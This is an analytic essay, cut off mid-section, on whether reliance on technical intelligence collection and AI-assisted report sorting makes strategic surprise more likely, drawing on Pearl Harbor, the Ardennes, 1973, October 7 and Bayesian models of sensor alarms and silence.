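# Overreliance on technical collection and AI as a cause of strategic surprise

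## What is strategic surprise, and how could better sensors make it more likely?

Strategic surprise is an attack or other major hostile move that a state fails to expect or prepare for and that affects the whole course of a conflict. Standard examples include the Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel on Yom Kippur in October 1973, al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on September 11, 2001, and the Hamas assault on southern Israel on October 7, 2023.

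Scholars differ on what counts as strategic surprise. Avner Barnea's *Strategic Surprise* (2025), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), quotes Ariel Levite's definition, in which a state suddenly realises that it has been working from a mistaken picture of the threat. That definition can include a peace offer, and Barnea counts the one that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, made to Israel in 1977. Azar Gat's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (INSS, 2024) uses the term only for surprise at the very start of a war.

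Within hours of the Hamas attack, commentators were blaming Israeli intelligence, partly for trusting technology too much, as Michel Wyss recounts in CTC Sentinel (2024), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott had already argued more broadly, in a 2017 book reviewed by Jervis, Dahl and colleagues (2018) in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-15*, that American agencies and the scholars who study them often put too much faith in technical collection, meaning intelligence that machines gather.

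### Warning and its sources

Warning intelligence, also called indications and warning, is the work of spotting signs of a coming attack and getting leaders to act on them. Strategic warning tells leaders that a serious threat is growing and requires action, for example that a neighbour is preparing for war. Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* (2025) describes tactical warning as concerning the timing, method, perpetrators and targets of a particular attack, for example that the neighbour's tanks will cross the river at dawn on Tuesday. American military planners picture a progression from strategic to tactical warning, with an ambiguous stage between. The Army War College's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* traces repeated failures to the search for an unambiguous final signal.

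Intelligence agencies sort their sources into disciplines. Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from intercepted calls, messages and other transmissions. Imagery comes from satellites, aircraft and cameras. Human intelligence (HUMINT) comes from agents and informers, and open-source intelligence (OSINT) from anything publicly available, such as broadcasts and social media. Technical collection includes SIGINT and imagery, along with radar and ground sensors.

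Each intelligence collection discipline reveals some things better than others. Gat writes that in the summer of 1990 American satellites could see everything in Iraq's build-up on the Kuwaiti border. The United States, Kuwait and Israeli military intelligence all took it for a bluff over a disputed oil field, and Iraq invaded. Analysts can count tanks in a photograph, but they can't see what a ruler means to do with them. An agent close to the ruler might know, but could also lie.

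A warning works only if somebody collects the information, analysts work out what it means, leaders believe the analysts, and the armed forces move. Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed. By Barnea's account, the United States and Britain told Ukraine's president in 2022 that Russia was about to invade and gave him the planned date, but he disregarded them. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, conclude that most warning failures combine faulty assumptions, analytic mistakes, obstacles to circulating reports and blindness among policymakers. Anyone who blames sensors for a surprise therefore has to say which step the sensors weakened.

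### Rival explanations

Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, published the founding study of strategic surprise, a book on Pearl Harbor, in 1962. Signs of the attack existed, but they were mixed with many irrelevant and misleading reports, and people could reliably tell the two apart only in hindsight. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her theory by saying that the Americans didn't see the signals amid the noise. A new sensor adds both signals and noise, so collecting more can make the signals harder to find.

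Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that analysts usually detect the relevant data, and that authorities often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He concluded that some failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, leaders have little time, and remedies such as appointing a devil's advocate create problems of their own. Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, again blamed the disbelief of political leaders. One of his footnotes repeats a story about a British Foreign Office man who denied every forecast of war from 1903 to 1950 and "was only wrong twice", since war is rare enough that a person who always denies it will usually be right.

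Michael Handel, who wrote on the surprise of 1973, gave one reason why the worst attacks are the hardest to believe in. Surprise attracts weak states and groups because it offers them things they could never win against an alert enemy. The stronger side expects such an attack to end in ruin, so it dismisses the warnings. Handel's risk paradox is that the bigger the gamble, "the less likely it seems and the less risky it becomes". *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) applies the paradox to Israeli officers who assessed Hamas's plans as if its fighters would first have to get through an alerted army. Wirtz doesn't extend it to sensors, but by Handel's logic, more cameras on a border should make reports of an assault less believable, even if every camera works, because the assault looks more foolhardy.

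A more hopeful school blames organisation. In this view, agencies hoard reports, or pass them up their own chain without sharing them with people elsewhere who hold related information. *Strategic surprise in the 21st century* (Coyne, Bassi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, restates the idea as "integration lag", in which reports accumulate but institutions combine them more slowly than events move. If that is right, reorganisation should help. Betts thinks such reforms decay, and Gat objects that surprise attacks succeeded throughout the twentieth century however the victim's intelligence services were organised.

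All three accounts assume that a warning was available before the attack. Levite doubts this. He argues that after an attack, observers pick out old reports that merely resemble it and treat them as signals, when the real gap was in collection. His view fits some cases better than others. Barnea points out that later studies of the German invasion of the Soviet Union, China's entry into the Korean War and the 1973 war found that officials had misread reliable intelligence.

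In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, compared intelligence failures with successes. He found that attacks fail when the defender has precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it. Broad warnings are "surprisingly easy to acquire" (quoted in Wyss), but leaders seldom act on them and could do little with them if they tried. Leaders do use precise warnings, but these are much harder to get. Dahl calls this the strategic warning paradox.

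A review of Dahl's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a US Air Force journal, contrasts Pearl Harbor, where the Americans lacked tactical intelligence, with the Battle of Midway six months later, where they had it and their commanders accepted it. The Midway intelligence came from codebreaking, so Dahl's best-known example of success relied on technical collection. A second review, in Æther, notes that the main difficulty in the conventional cases was persuading leaders, while in the terrorist cases a lack of specific intelligence mattered about as much.

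### Six pathways from better sensors to worse warning

An extra sensor can't by itself leave a state knowing less. It can make surprise more likely only if buying it changes something else, such as the budget, analysts' attention, the enemy's behaviour or the position of the troops. The claim that technology makes surprise more likely combines six claims about what changes, and evidence for one of them does little to support the others.

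Displacement is the most familiar mechanism. Money and talent spent on machines are taken from human work, such as running agents, training linguists and learning how an opponent thinks. Technical collection also depends on linguists, because someone has to translate the intercepts. To confirm displacement, an investigator would need staffing or budget records showing that the human side shrank as the technical side grew, and evidence that the missing knowledge was of a kind an agent or a linguist could have supplied. The claim fails if human collection held steady, or if the target was so closed that no realistic number of recruiters would have got in. Wyss notes that human sources inside armed groups are valuable but hard to obtain.

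Sensors can also mislead when they detect nothing. An officer may conclude that nothing is happening when the opponent has evaded the sensor or the equipment has failed. How strongly a lack of alarms indicates safety depends on how likely the sensor was to detect that particular attack, which people seldom estimate. They are more likely to make this mistake when the sensor has a good record. A lecture script from the US Center for Homeland Defense and Security (CHDS) lists an "Ultra syndrome" among the obstacles to warning. The term, which recalls the Allied codebreaking of the Second World War, usually means excessive trust in a source that has been right before. Logs or testimony in which officers gave the absence of alarms as their reason for standing down would support this pathway. If the alarms did sound and officers explained them away, the cause was what they already believed.

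Once opponents know their phones are tapped, they can send messages by courier and use the phones to mislead whoever is listening. Wirtz reports that before October 7, Hamas discussed the raid only through couriers and secure landlines, and that on systems it knew Israel had compromised, it spoke of a decision not to renew hostilities. Hiding real preparations and showing false ones is known as denial and deception, and the Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) calls it the easiest way to achieve surprise. If most of a state's sources depend on the same channel, one countermeasure can defeat all of those sources at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

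Showing that better sensors contributed to a surprise requires evidence that the attacker knew roughly what they covered and changed its habits to suit, while the defender went on trusting the old coverage. Secrecy alone isn't enough, because an attacker who told only a handful of commanders would have evaded spies as well as microphones. Avoiding sensors also hampers the attacker, since couriers are slow and few, so a sensor that the enemy goes to great trouble to avoid may still be useful.

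Swamping is Wohlstetter's noise problem on a much larger scale. Coyne and colleagues quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote that a wealth of information "creates a poverty of attention". There is a fairly clear test for whether swamping caused a failure. If the decisive item is later found unread or untranslated in a queue that had grown with collection, swamping was the cause. If somebody read it, understood it and sent it upwards, and a superior rejected it, volume was not the problem. Hanauer and Connell describe October 7 largely as the second case.

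Deference to a machine's conclusions matters more as software, including AI, takes over the sorting and flagging of reports. Psychologists distinguish between automation bias and automation complacency. Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, either by missing what it misses or by following it when it is wrong. Automation complacency is checking less closely because one thinks a machine is watching. Experimenters can measure both in a laboratory. Investigators of a historical case need rarer evidence, a record showing that people checked less after the system arrived or that someone dropped the right answer because the system's output contradicted it. Evidence that operators distrusted the system, or that people had settled on the wrong assessment before the software ran, would count against deference as an explanation.

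The remaining pathway is dependence. If planners expect warning, they can keep fewer troops at the border and call up the rest in time. Israel made this choice early. Barnea recounts that David Ben-Gurion, then prime minister, wanted a small regular army with large reserves so that the country could afford to develop, while his chief of staff, Yigael Yadin, opposed the cuts. Ben-Gurion's argument was about the cost of soldiers and had little to do with sensors, so the doctrine alone doesn't show that technology made Israel complacent. Planning papers that cite a new sensor or fence as a reason to station fewer troops at the border would be stronger evidence. The case would be weaker if troops left because another front needed them.

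Dependence also differs from the other five in that it can make surprise more damaging without changing how likely it is. On the Golan Heights in 1973, by contrast, Military Intelligence judged that no war was coming, but its reports of Syrian forces massing still led commanders to raise the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. Gat credits the reinforcement with saving the front.

### Why one case proves little

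A surprise attack on a state with superb technology doesn't show that the technology was to blame, because every wealthy state has superb technology, including in the years when nobody surprises it. Robert Jervis, introducing the roundtable on Bar-Joseph and McDermott's book, points out that a factor present in every failure may also be present in the successes, in which case it can't explain the difference. He says almost all studies of intelligence failure, including his own, looked only at failures, though he had urged his students to study both.

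Surprise attacks also worked long before satellites existed. Gat lists 13 attempts to open a war with a surprise attack in the twentieth century, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and all 13 succeeded. If surprise attacks usually succeed whatever equipment the defender has, a successful attack on a well-equipped defender is mainly evidence that the equipment did not prevent surprise, which is a much weaker finding than that the equipment helped cause it.

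Gat's perfect record probably overstates the attackers' success, however, because an attacker who sees the other side mobilise can call the operation off, and the case never enters the list. Gat gives this objection little weight. He argues that the wars of the century are well documented and that attackers free to choose their moment should still have misjudged it sometimes. But a cancelled attack is hard to recognise even with good documents, because it looks like a false alarm. Betts quotes Avi Shlaim, a historian of the 1973 failure, as saying that "successes may be indistinguishable from failures." Some correct warnings from sensors are presumably missing from the record for this reason, and nobody knows how many.

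To settle whether better sensors made a surprise more likely, investigators would have to compare the surprised state with the same state had it bought fewer sensors and spent the money elsewhere. Since that second case never happened, they can only approximate the comparison. They can compare failures with cases where technical collection gave good warning, or look for dated documents in which officials cited a sensor as their reason for moving troops or ignoring a report. Experiments provide a real control group, but their volunteers are not making decisions about a real border.

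## What does a quiet sensor prove?

An officer who hears nothing from a good sensor has some reason to relax, and Bayes' rule can be used to work out how much. The rule starts with an estimate of how likely something is. It then needs estimates of how likely a new piece of evidence would be if that thing were true and if it were false. The more those two estimates differ, the more the original estimate should change. Evidence that is equally likely either way shouldn't change it at all.

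CIA analysts used Bayes' rule in the mid-1970s to track the risk of war in several regions. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* works through a simplified example. An analyst starts with a 10% chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst judges this remark 99% likely if an offensive is coming and 80% likely if it isn't. The chance rises only to 12%, because finance ministers complain about the economy in peacetime too.

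### Silence

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack in any given week is 2%. A border sensor detects 90% of attack preparations and gives a false alarm in 5% of peaceful weeks. Over 1,000 such weeks there are 20 attacks, and the sensor sounds before 18 of them and stays silent before two. In the 980 peaceful weeks it sounds 49 times and stays silent 931 times. An attack comes in two of the 933 silent weeks, so the chance of attack in a silent week is about 0.2%, down from 2%.

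Corporate network defenders already reason this way. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) assumes a 2% chance of a break-in on any given day and similar rates of detection and false alarm. After a day without alerts, the chance falls to 0.21%, which is low enough in the paper's model to leave the network running.

If the opponent learns what the sensor covers and moves its planning elsewhere, detection might fall to 10%. The sensor would then be silent before 18 of the 20 attacks, and silence would lower the chance of attack only from 2% to about 1.9%. If the sensor is off, as Israel's secret listening devices in Egypt reportedly were for most of the last days before the 1973 war, it is silent every week whether or not an attack is coming, so the chance stays at 2%.

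An officer at headquarters can't tell these cases apart, because the sensor is silent in all of them. If he believes it detects 90% of preparations when it really detects 10%, he will prepare for a risk of 0.2% when the true risk is almost nine times higher. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that an attacker would have found the way around, he should put the risk at about 0.7% when the sensor is silent, more than three times the figure for a sensor he fully trusts.

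Silence can also be a warning if a channel normally carries a lot of traffic. Suppose the channel falls silent in 5% of peaceful weeks but in half of the weeks before an attack. A silent week should then raise an estimated 2% chance of attack to about 17%. Analysts easily miss this kind of evidence because, as Schweitzer points out, news reports cover events and changes, and nobody reports that things are as they were. He compares this missing evidence to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that didn't bark. His group's partial remedy was to add a question to the list of evidence when it seemed necessary: how likely is it that we would see only these events if an attack were coming, and if it weren't?

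The Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor is the best-known real case. On November 26, 1941, eleven days before the raid, American listeners picked up the last signals they attributed to the Japanese aircraft carriers. Intelligence reports in the following days included the line "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters", which a reader could easily take to mean that the fleet was at home. According to the Army War College article, Lieutenant Commander Layton, a naval intelligence officer in Hawaii, assumed it was. He knew that carriers usually used their radios differently at sea than in port, and he wasn't hearing the patterns of carriers at sea.

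In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) modeled the analysts' problem with Bayes' rule, updating the carriers' likely position after each silent half-day. They judged silence 80% likely if the carriers were in home waters and also 80% likely if they were crossing open ocean out of range of any target, so silence could not help distinguish between these two possibilities. They put the probability of silence at only 20% if the carriers were near China or the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific, so silence was evidence against those locations. They also allowed for broken equipment, giving the two American listening stations a 70% and a 90% chance of working and treating silence as uninformative if both were down.

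Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that the silence carried considerable information, but their model gives only a 2.5% chance, as of December 6, of an attack on Oahu within a week. American officers still had reason to give Layton's assumption less weight, because in March 1941 a study by two senior commanders in Hawaii had warned that a fast raiding force might arrive without any warning from intelligence.

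### Alarms

In the illustrative example, the sensor sounds 67 times in 1,000 weeks, and 18 of those alarms are real. After an alarm, the chance of attack is therefore about 27%, up from 2%. Most alarms are false even though the sensor is good, because peaceful weeks far outnumber weeks with an attack.

The rarer attacks are, the more likely an alarm is to be false. If the starting chance is 0.1% a week, the same alarm raises it only to about 1.8%. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, which grew out of CIA-sponsored tests, uses a form of the rule that multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if war is imminent than if it isn't. The example sensor's alarm has a ratio of 18 (90% divided by 5%) whatever the starting odds, so odds of 1 to 49 become 18 to 49, and odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999.

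Searching a whole population for a few plotters is the extreme case. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that once the expected number of false flags far exceeds the expected number of true ones, a flag is almost worthless, however rarely the system errs on any one person. If a system catches nine of ten plotters among a million people and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, investigators get about 1,000 false leads with the nine real ones. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* reports a rough estimate by the security expert Bruce Schneier that data-mining for terrorists would produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat.

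On a border, the result is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms stop responding even to true ones. If the starting chance of an attack is 0.1% a week, the example sensor gives about 50 false alarms in 19 years for one attack. An officer on a two-year posting would probably hear about five alarms, all false, and would be right each time he ignored one.

He is partly justified, since 1.8% is a low probability. But five false alarms in two years is what the sensor's false-alarm rate predicts, so they aren't evidence that it has got worse. The next alarm would still raise the probability of an attack to about 18 times what it was the day before. If an alert would prevent the whole loss from an attack, a 1.8% chance justifies one whenever that loss is more than about 57 times the cost of the alert.

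Blum and Paté-Cornell's model recommends an alert for Oahu on December 2, when the chance of an attack there was still too small to show up on their graph, because they rated an unexpected strike 100,000 times as bad as an alert. They say they based these values only on their own sense of history. The argument for weighing stakes is sound, but the December 2 date is weak evidence of what a better analyst would have done.

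An opponent can also deliberately make alarms less informative by giving the defender innocent reasons for them. Egypt held an exercise near the Suez Canal every year from the late 1960s, and the Army War College article argues that this taught Israeli intelligence to expect an annual surge of troops. In the example, if exercises cause false alarms in 50% of peaceful weeks instead of 5%, an alarm raises the chance of attack from 2% to only 3.5%.

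Something similar can happen without any deception. Zlotnick imagines a large state that threatens a small neighbour for months and then moves troops to the border. By then, analysts who doubt an invasion have already concluded that the large state is applying pressure. Troop movements fit that explanation nearly as well as they fit an invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the most alarming evidence barely changes anyone's mind. He says experienced analysts know this problem well.

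If an analyst starts by giving war a zero probability, no alarm or other evidence, however reliable, can raise it. Schweitzer therefore tells analysts to replace every zero with a very small number.

### Watching for rare events

The 90% detection rate in the example is for a device, but a person usually still has to look at what the device shows, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established it, searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials and 30% when they appeared in 1%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that result and lists later studies that found the effect in baggage X-rays, mammograms and driving hazards. Real targets are even rarer than those in the laboratory. *The role of feedback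 in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts their prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

If a sensor detects 90% of preparations and a watcher misses 30% of what it shows, the two together detect 63%. A week with no warning then leaves the chance of attack at about 0.8%, four times the figure for the sensor alone.

People seem to miss rare targets partly because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Planting test targets and telling people afterwards whether they found them helps. But in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that the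 benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the one people later had to find. Their volunteers got better at spotting the features of the targets they had practised on, but didn't inspect more of the display. A border unit that always drills against the same kind of raid might likewise improve mainly at noticing that kind of raid, though this extrapolates from volunteers looking for a T among Ls to soldiers on night shifts.

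### Warnings that cancel themselves

A defender's reaction to a warning can make the attacker call off the attack, and the warning then looks false. Gat's list leaves out such cases. Wyss, in CTC Sentinel, calls this effect the warning paradox, which differs from Dahl's strategic warning paradox. Wyss's example is the eve of Passover 2023, when Hamas reportedly cancelled an assault after seeing Israeli forces move, and the army recorded the episode as a false alarm.

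The effect on trust can be large. Of 100 alarms from the example sensor, 27 are real. If the defender reinforces every time, and the opponent then postpones in two out of three real cases, an attack follows only nine of the alarms. The sensor then appears to have been right 9% of the time, although it was right 27% of the time. Officers who judge it by that record will trust the next alarm only a third as much as they should.

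Keeping a more careful record only partly solves this. In the CIA's forecasts in the 1970s, the estimated chance of certain hostilities sometimes rose and then fell without any fighting. Schweitzer argues that such an estimate can't really count as wrong, since war might have broken out if other events had coincided. That is fair, but a forecaster could excuse any false alarm the same way.

### Several sensors, one weakness

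Adding sensors makes silence stronger evidence that no attack is coming, provided the sensors miss independently. Three such sensors that each miss 10% of preparations would all miss the same attack only 0.1% of the time. When all three are silent, the example's 2% chance of attack would fall to about 1 in 42,000. False alarms would also become more common, with at least one of the three sounding in about one peaceful week in seven.

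The 0.1% figure assumes that the sensors fail independently. But a phone tap, a radio intercept and a system that tracks mobile phones all stop working if the opponent stops using electronics. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an attacker would avoid all three at once. Then all three miss about 30% of attacks, since they rarely all fail in the other 70% of cases. After a silent week the chance of attack is about 0.7%, roughly 300 times what the officer who assumes independence believes. This is a common-cause failure, and a fourth sensor of the same kind would make almost no difference. Even a fairly poor source would help if it had a different weakness. For example, an informer who reports only half of the attacks that the sensors miss would cut the joint failure rate from 30% to 15%.

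Blum and Paté-Cornell deal with the problem by treating sources that depend on each other as a single source. That works if the analyst knows about the connection, but sometimes the sources are connected only because the same analyst judges them all. Zlotnick observes that people judge how reliable a report is partly by whether it fits what they already think. In 1962, analysts who couldn't believe that the Soviet Union would do something as foolish as put missiles in Cuba were inclined to doubt the refugees who said they had seen some. If one sceptical officer reads the output of every sensor, his scepticism can lead him to dismiss all of them.

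### What the arithmetic leaves out

Nobody knows how likely an attack is before the evidence comes in, because attacks are too rare to estimate this from past cases. The choice of starting figure can affect the result more than the evidence does. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model gave a 71% chance of a carrier attack on Manila Bay by December 11 when it started from the beliefs they had reconstructed, but 16% when it started with every target equally likely.

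Checking such estimates against events is slow. Zlotnick notes that things usually stay as they are, so in most tests of a warning method nothing happens, and nobody can pick out in advance the cases that will end in surprise. The CIA's reports on the Arab-Israeli conflict, which ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976, correctly predicted that no war would come, but the Foreign Office man in Betts's story, who denied every forecast of war, would have been just as accurate.

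Detection rates are hardly better known. A state can test a sensor against its own troops playing the enemy, but the result holds only for people who move as those troops do. The result also goes out of date, as Zlotnick says evidence in general does because governments change their minds. A detection rate measured before the opponent changed its telephones may no longer hold.

Bayes' rule also leaves out the opponent's reaction to the sensor, and so do most models that use it. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an American alert has no effect on where the Japanese fleet goes. Real opponents study the sensor and choose accordingly. Suppose the attacker in the example knows exactly which of its 20 attacks the sensor would catch. It might give up those 18 and launch the other two. The sensor has then prevented nine attacks out of ten, but every alarm it gives is false and it misses both attacks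 that happen. Or the attacker might rework the 18 until they too escape detection. Then the sensor misses all 20, and the chance of attack after a quiet week is 2.1%, slightly higher than if nobody had built the sensor.

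## How have low-tech opponents got past advanced sensors?

Opponents have got past advanced sensors in four main ways. They have stayed off the channel the sensor monitors, given it false signs to detect, repeated harmless activity until the people watching stopped paying attention, and worked while the sensor was pointed elsewhere. Most operations mix these methods. Capable states have used them too, as when Germany in 1944 and India in 1998 chose couriers, darkness and camouflage.

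### Staying off the channel

On December 16, 1944, Germany attacked through the Ardennes, a hilly, forested region of Belgium and Luxembourg. One American corps held about 85 miles of front there, with roughly a third of the troops that US doctrine called for. For months, Allied commanders had received Ultra, German radio messages decrypted at Bletchley Park in England. They thought Germany was short of men and fuel, and expected its remaining tanks to counterattack farther north, near Cologne, once the Allies had crossed the Roer River.

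Hitler kept the plan for the Battle of the Bulge secret by limiting who knew about it and how they communicated, according to a chapter by Hugh Cole, the US Army's official historian of the battle, in Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*. At each of the two headquarters that would run the offensive, only the commander, three staff officers and an aide took part in the early planning. Liaison officers carried messages between headquarters under Gestapo surveillance. Hitler forbade them to fly because a plane carrying German attack plans had come down in Belgium in 1940. In the Eifel, the German hills facing the Americans, the assembling units kept off the radio and moved only at night. The main build-up began around November 10, 1944, and stayed secret for about five weeks.

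Bletchley's analysts did pick up some signs of the Ardennes offensive, although in the popular version Ultra detected nothing. *Records and Memory*, by a former historian of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, who blogs as siginthistorian (2025), quotes an account that Bletchley's traffic analysts wrote in the summer of 1945. Traffic analysts study who transmits to whom and how often, without needing to read the messages. German army radio was so quiet in November 1944 that the codebreakers broke the main army key in the west only three times. But in the second half of the month, several networks of the attacking army group came back on the air, and on November 28 a new one appeared for the Sixth Panzer Army, which was to lead the offensive. Analysts had also connected two earlier day-long silences with a formation moving to a new position, so the quiet was some evidence that the Germans were moving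 troops. However, units near the German border also had landlines and needed their radios less.

Writing about forty years later, Neil Webster, one of those analysts, said he had read a message setting up a network for all the armoured divisions and ordering them to stay almost silent. He said a meeting of officers then decided not to pass on their suspicion of a counteroffensive because they would look silly if they were wrong. The 1945 account, however, reports no indication of the offensive in army decrypts, and siginthistorian cautions against relying on either the records or the memories without knowing how the intelligence was produced.

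In *The Ardennes Campaign*, a 1980 talk to analysts at the US National Security Agency, the military historian Forrest Pogue blamed "undue reliance on intercept material" for the Allies' surprise at the German attack of December 1944. Pogue, who interviewed the Allied intelligence chiefs after the war, had an assistant collate every unit's reports from September 1 to the day of the attack. Prisoners, air reconnaissance, patrols and spies had together given a good picture of the build-up. Pogue says staffs explained it away because they assumed Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted German messages, would have revealed a coming attack. When they learned that the Germans had strict orders to save petrol, they concluded that Germany was running out, but the Germans were saving it for the offensive.

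Pogue shows that the staffs had other evidence and misread it. His claim that Ultra was the reason is less convincing, because he also describes causes that didn't depend on codebreaking. The staffs thought the war was nearly over and that the cautious Field Marshal von Rundstedt was in charge, when Hitler was. The intelligence chief of the American First Army, which the Germans attacked, disliked outside sources so much that Pogue thinks the army might have been surprised even with Ultra.

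Cole calls the episode a "gross failure by Allied ground and air intelligence" and says the Allies looked for the enemy in a mirror and saw their own intentions. He wrote while Ultra was still secret, so his silence about it doesn't count against Pogue. But his account of the German precautions weakens the case against Ultra. Hitler reissued his security rules from 1940, and the artillery planners copied those of Germany's March 1918 offensive, which had also escaped detection. Germany never learned that the Allies were reading its main ciphers, so it restricted its radios as an ordinary precaution before a surprise attack, not as a response to Ultra.

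Couriers are more central to accounts of Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise held in 2002. The *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* reports more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, in live and computer-simulated operations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, called Red. According to We Are The Mighty's *A Marine Corps general led a fictional Iran against the US military*, the American side, called Blue, knocked out Red's microwave towers and fibre-optic lines and expected Van Riper to switch to satellite and mobile phones that it could monitor. He used motorcycle messengers instead, and his opening strike crippled the Blue fleet.

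The couriers, like the light signals that Red used to launch aircraft without radio, existed only in the simulation. *Millennium Challenge 2002*, an encyclopedia article, adds that the Blue fleet was close to Red's shore and that neutral ships and aircraft nearby restricted the fleet's automated defences. The exercise is good evidence of what Blue's planners assumed, but it can't show how much the couriers contributed to the strike or how a real army would cope with the delay of sending orders by motorcycle.

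Van Riper called the exercise "rigged". Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the command that ran it partly agreed, acknowledging in its after-action review that the organisers had constrained free play so that Blue would win. Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), makes narrower claims than its reputation suggests. He labels his evaluations subjective and says that his team could observe Blue's operating concepts but not the effects of the new technical systems.

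### Feeding the sensor false signs

Opponents who know what a sensor detects, or what the software sorting its data will flag, can supply those signs. While the Germans kept their radios quiet in the Eifel, they increased radio traffic around Cologne to match the troops gathering there. They moved columns by daylight, repaired roads with little camouflage, and brought in extra anti-aircraft guns, whose fire Allied pilots were bound to notice. On November 20 they created a fictitious Twenty-Fifth Army of ten divisions, some of which belonged to the Sixth Panzer Army. Neutrals and double agents passed on the story that all this was a reserve to stop an Allied breakthrough to the Rhine. Much of the force was real, but it would slip south just before the attack.

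Cole thinks it is impossible to tell how much the display achieved, because the Allies were already convinced that the Germans would fight in the north. Allied headquarters couldn't agree where the Sixth Panzer Army was, and Eisenhower's staff reported on December 10 that they had only "vague rumours" of it. Pilots saw trains loaded with Tiger tanks on a line that led to the Roer, with a branch south to the Eifel, and intelligence officers assumed the tanks were going to the Roer. The false signs probably worked by not contradicting what the Allies already believed, which takes much less skill than planting a new belief.

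The deception of American sensors in Laos is a more famous example, but a weaker one. In late 1967 the US Air Force began using a system called Igloo White to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of routes that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the South. Aircraft dropped sensors along the trail, and other aircraft relayed the signals to a surveillance centre (National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, *Igloo White*). Correll's *Igloo White* puts the number of sensors at 20,000.

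Popular accounts say that the North Vietnamese fooled Igloo White's microphones with recordings of engines and its chemical detectors with urine. The Air Force's counts of destroyed trucks were certainly inflated, and the CIA discounted them heavily. But the inflated counts aren't evidence of trickery. A roadside sensor could detect a truck without detecting whether a bomb hit it, so the Air Force could have overcounted even if every signal was genuine. Igloo White was also built to find targets, so its errors affected estimates of the bombing's success more than warnings of an attack.

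### Repeating harmless activity

The Ardennes had been quiet since September, and both armies used it to rest tired divisions and break in new ones. New German divisions had appeared opposite the Americans before and soon moved on. By December, Cole writes, American intelligence treated any new division there as "no more than a bird of passage" on its way north or south. Before the attack, the American corps holding the sector identified only four of the ten divisions opposite it, and the division next to it identified only three of twelve.

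Each new report then had a harmless explanation. The 28th Infantry Division heard heavy traffic on the nights before the attack and noted that the same thing had happened three weeks earlier, when a German unit had pulled out. Prisoners captured on December 15 said a big attack was coming within days, but two of them didn't take it seriously, because their officers had promised attacks before. Cole finds seven warning signs in the corps reports for the last three days before the attack, but only one seemed important enough to mention at army group headquarters. At a briefing there that began at 9:15 on the morning of the attack, an officer presented it as confirmation that a German division was being relieved.

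There is no sign that the Germans rotated divisions to dull American attention. Pogue says they "played that game" very well once the build-up began, but the American habit they exploited had grown out of routine troop movements. The American explanation had been correct for about three months, so it was reasonable to give the next report less weight. Cole doubts that the seven signs, even together, would have justified a major change in troop positions.

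The belief that nothing happened in the Ardennes also limited air reconnaissance there. Bad weather grounded all American reconnaissance flights on only one of the five days before the attack. Yet three of the 71 missions that the group supporting First Army flew from December 10 to 15 went to the area directly opposite the threatened corps. The corps's divisions asked for more, but their requests ranked below those from the fronts where the Allies were attacking.

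### Working in the gaps

Washington had been trying to prevent India's nuclear tests of May 11 and 13, 1998, but didn't see them coming. In late 1995, American satellites had detected test preparations at Pokhran, India's test site in the Rajasthan desert, and India called off the test after the American ambassador protested. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) says that the ambassador showed Indian officials the satellite images, and that they learned from them what American analysts looked for.

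The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took power in March 1998 on a promise to "induct" nuclear weapons. Indian officials told American visitors that they planned nothing hasty. A CIA paper of April 13, described in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006), suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. By then scientists had been preparing the test site for more than three weeks, and the government had just agreed on a date for the tests.

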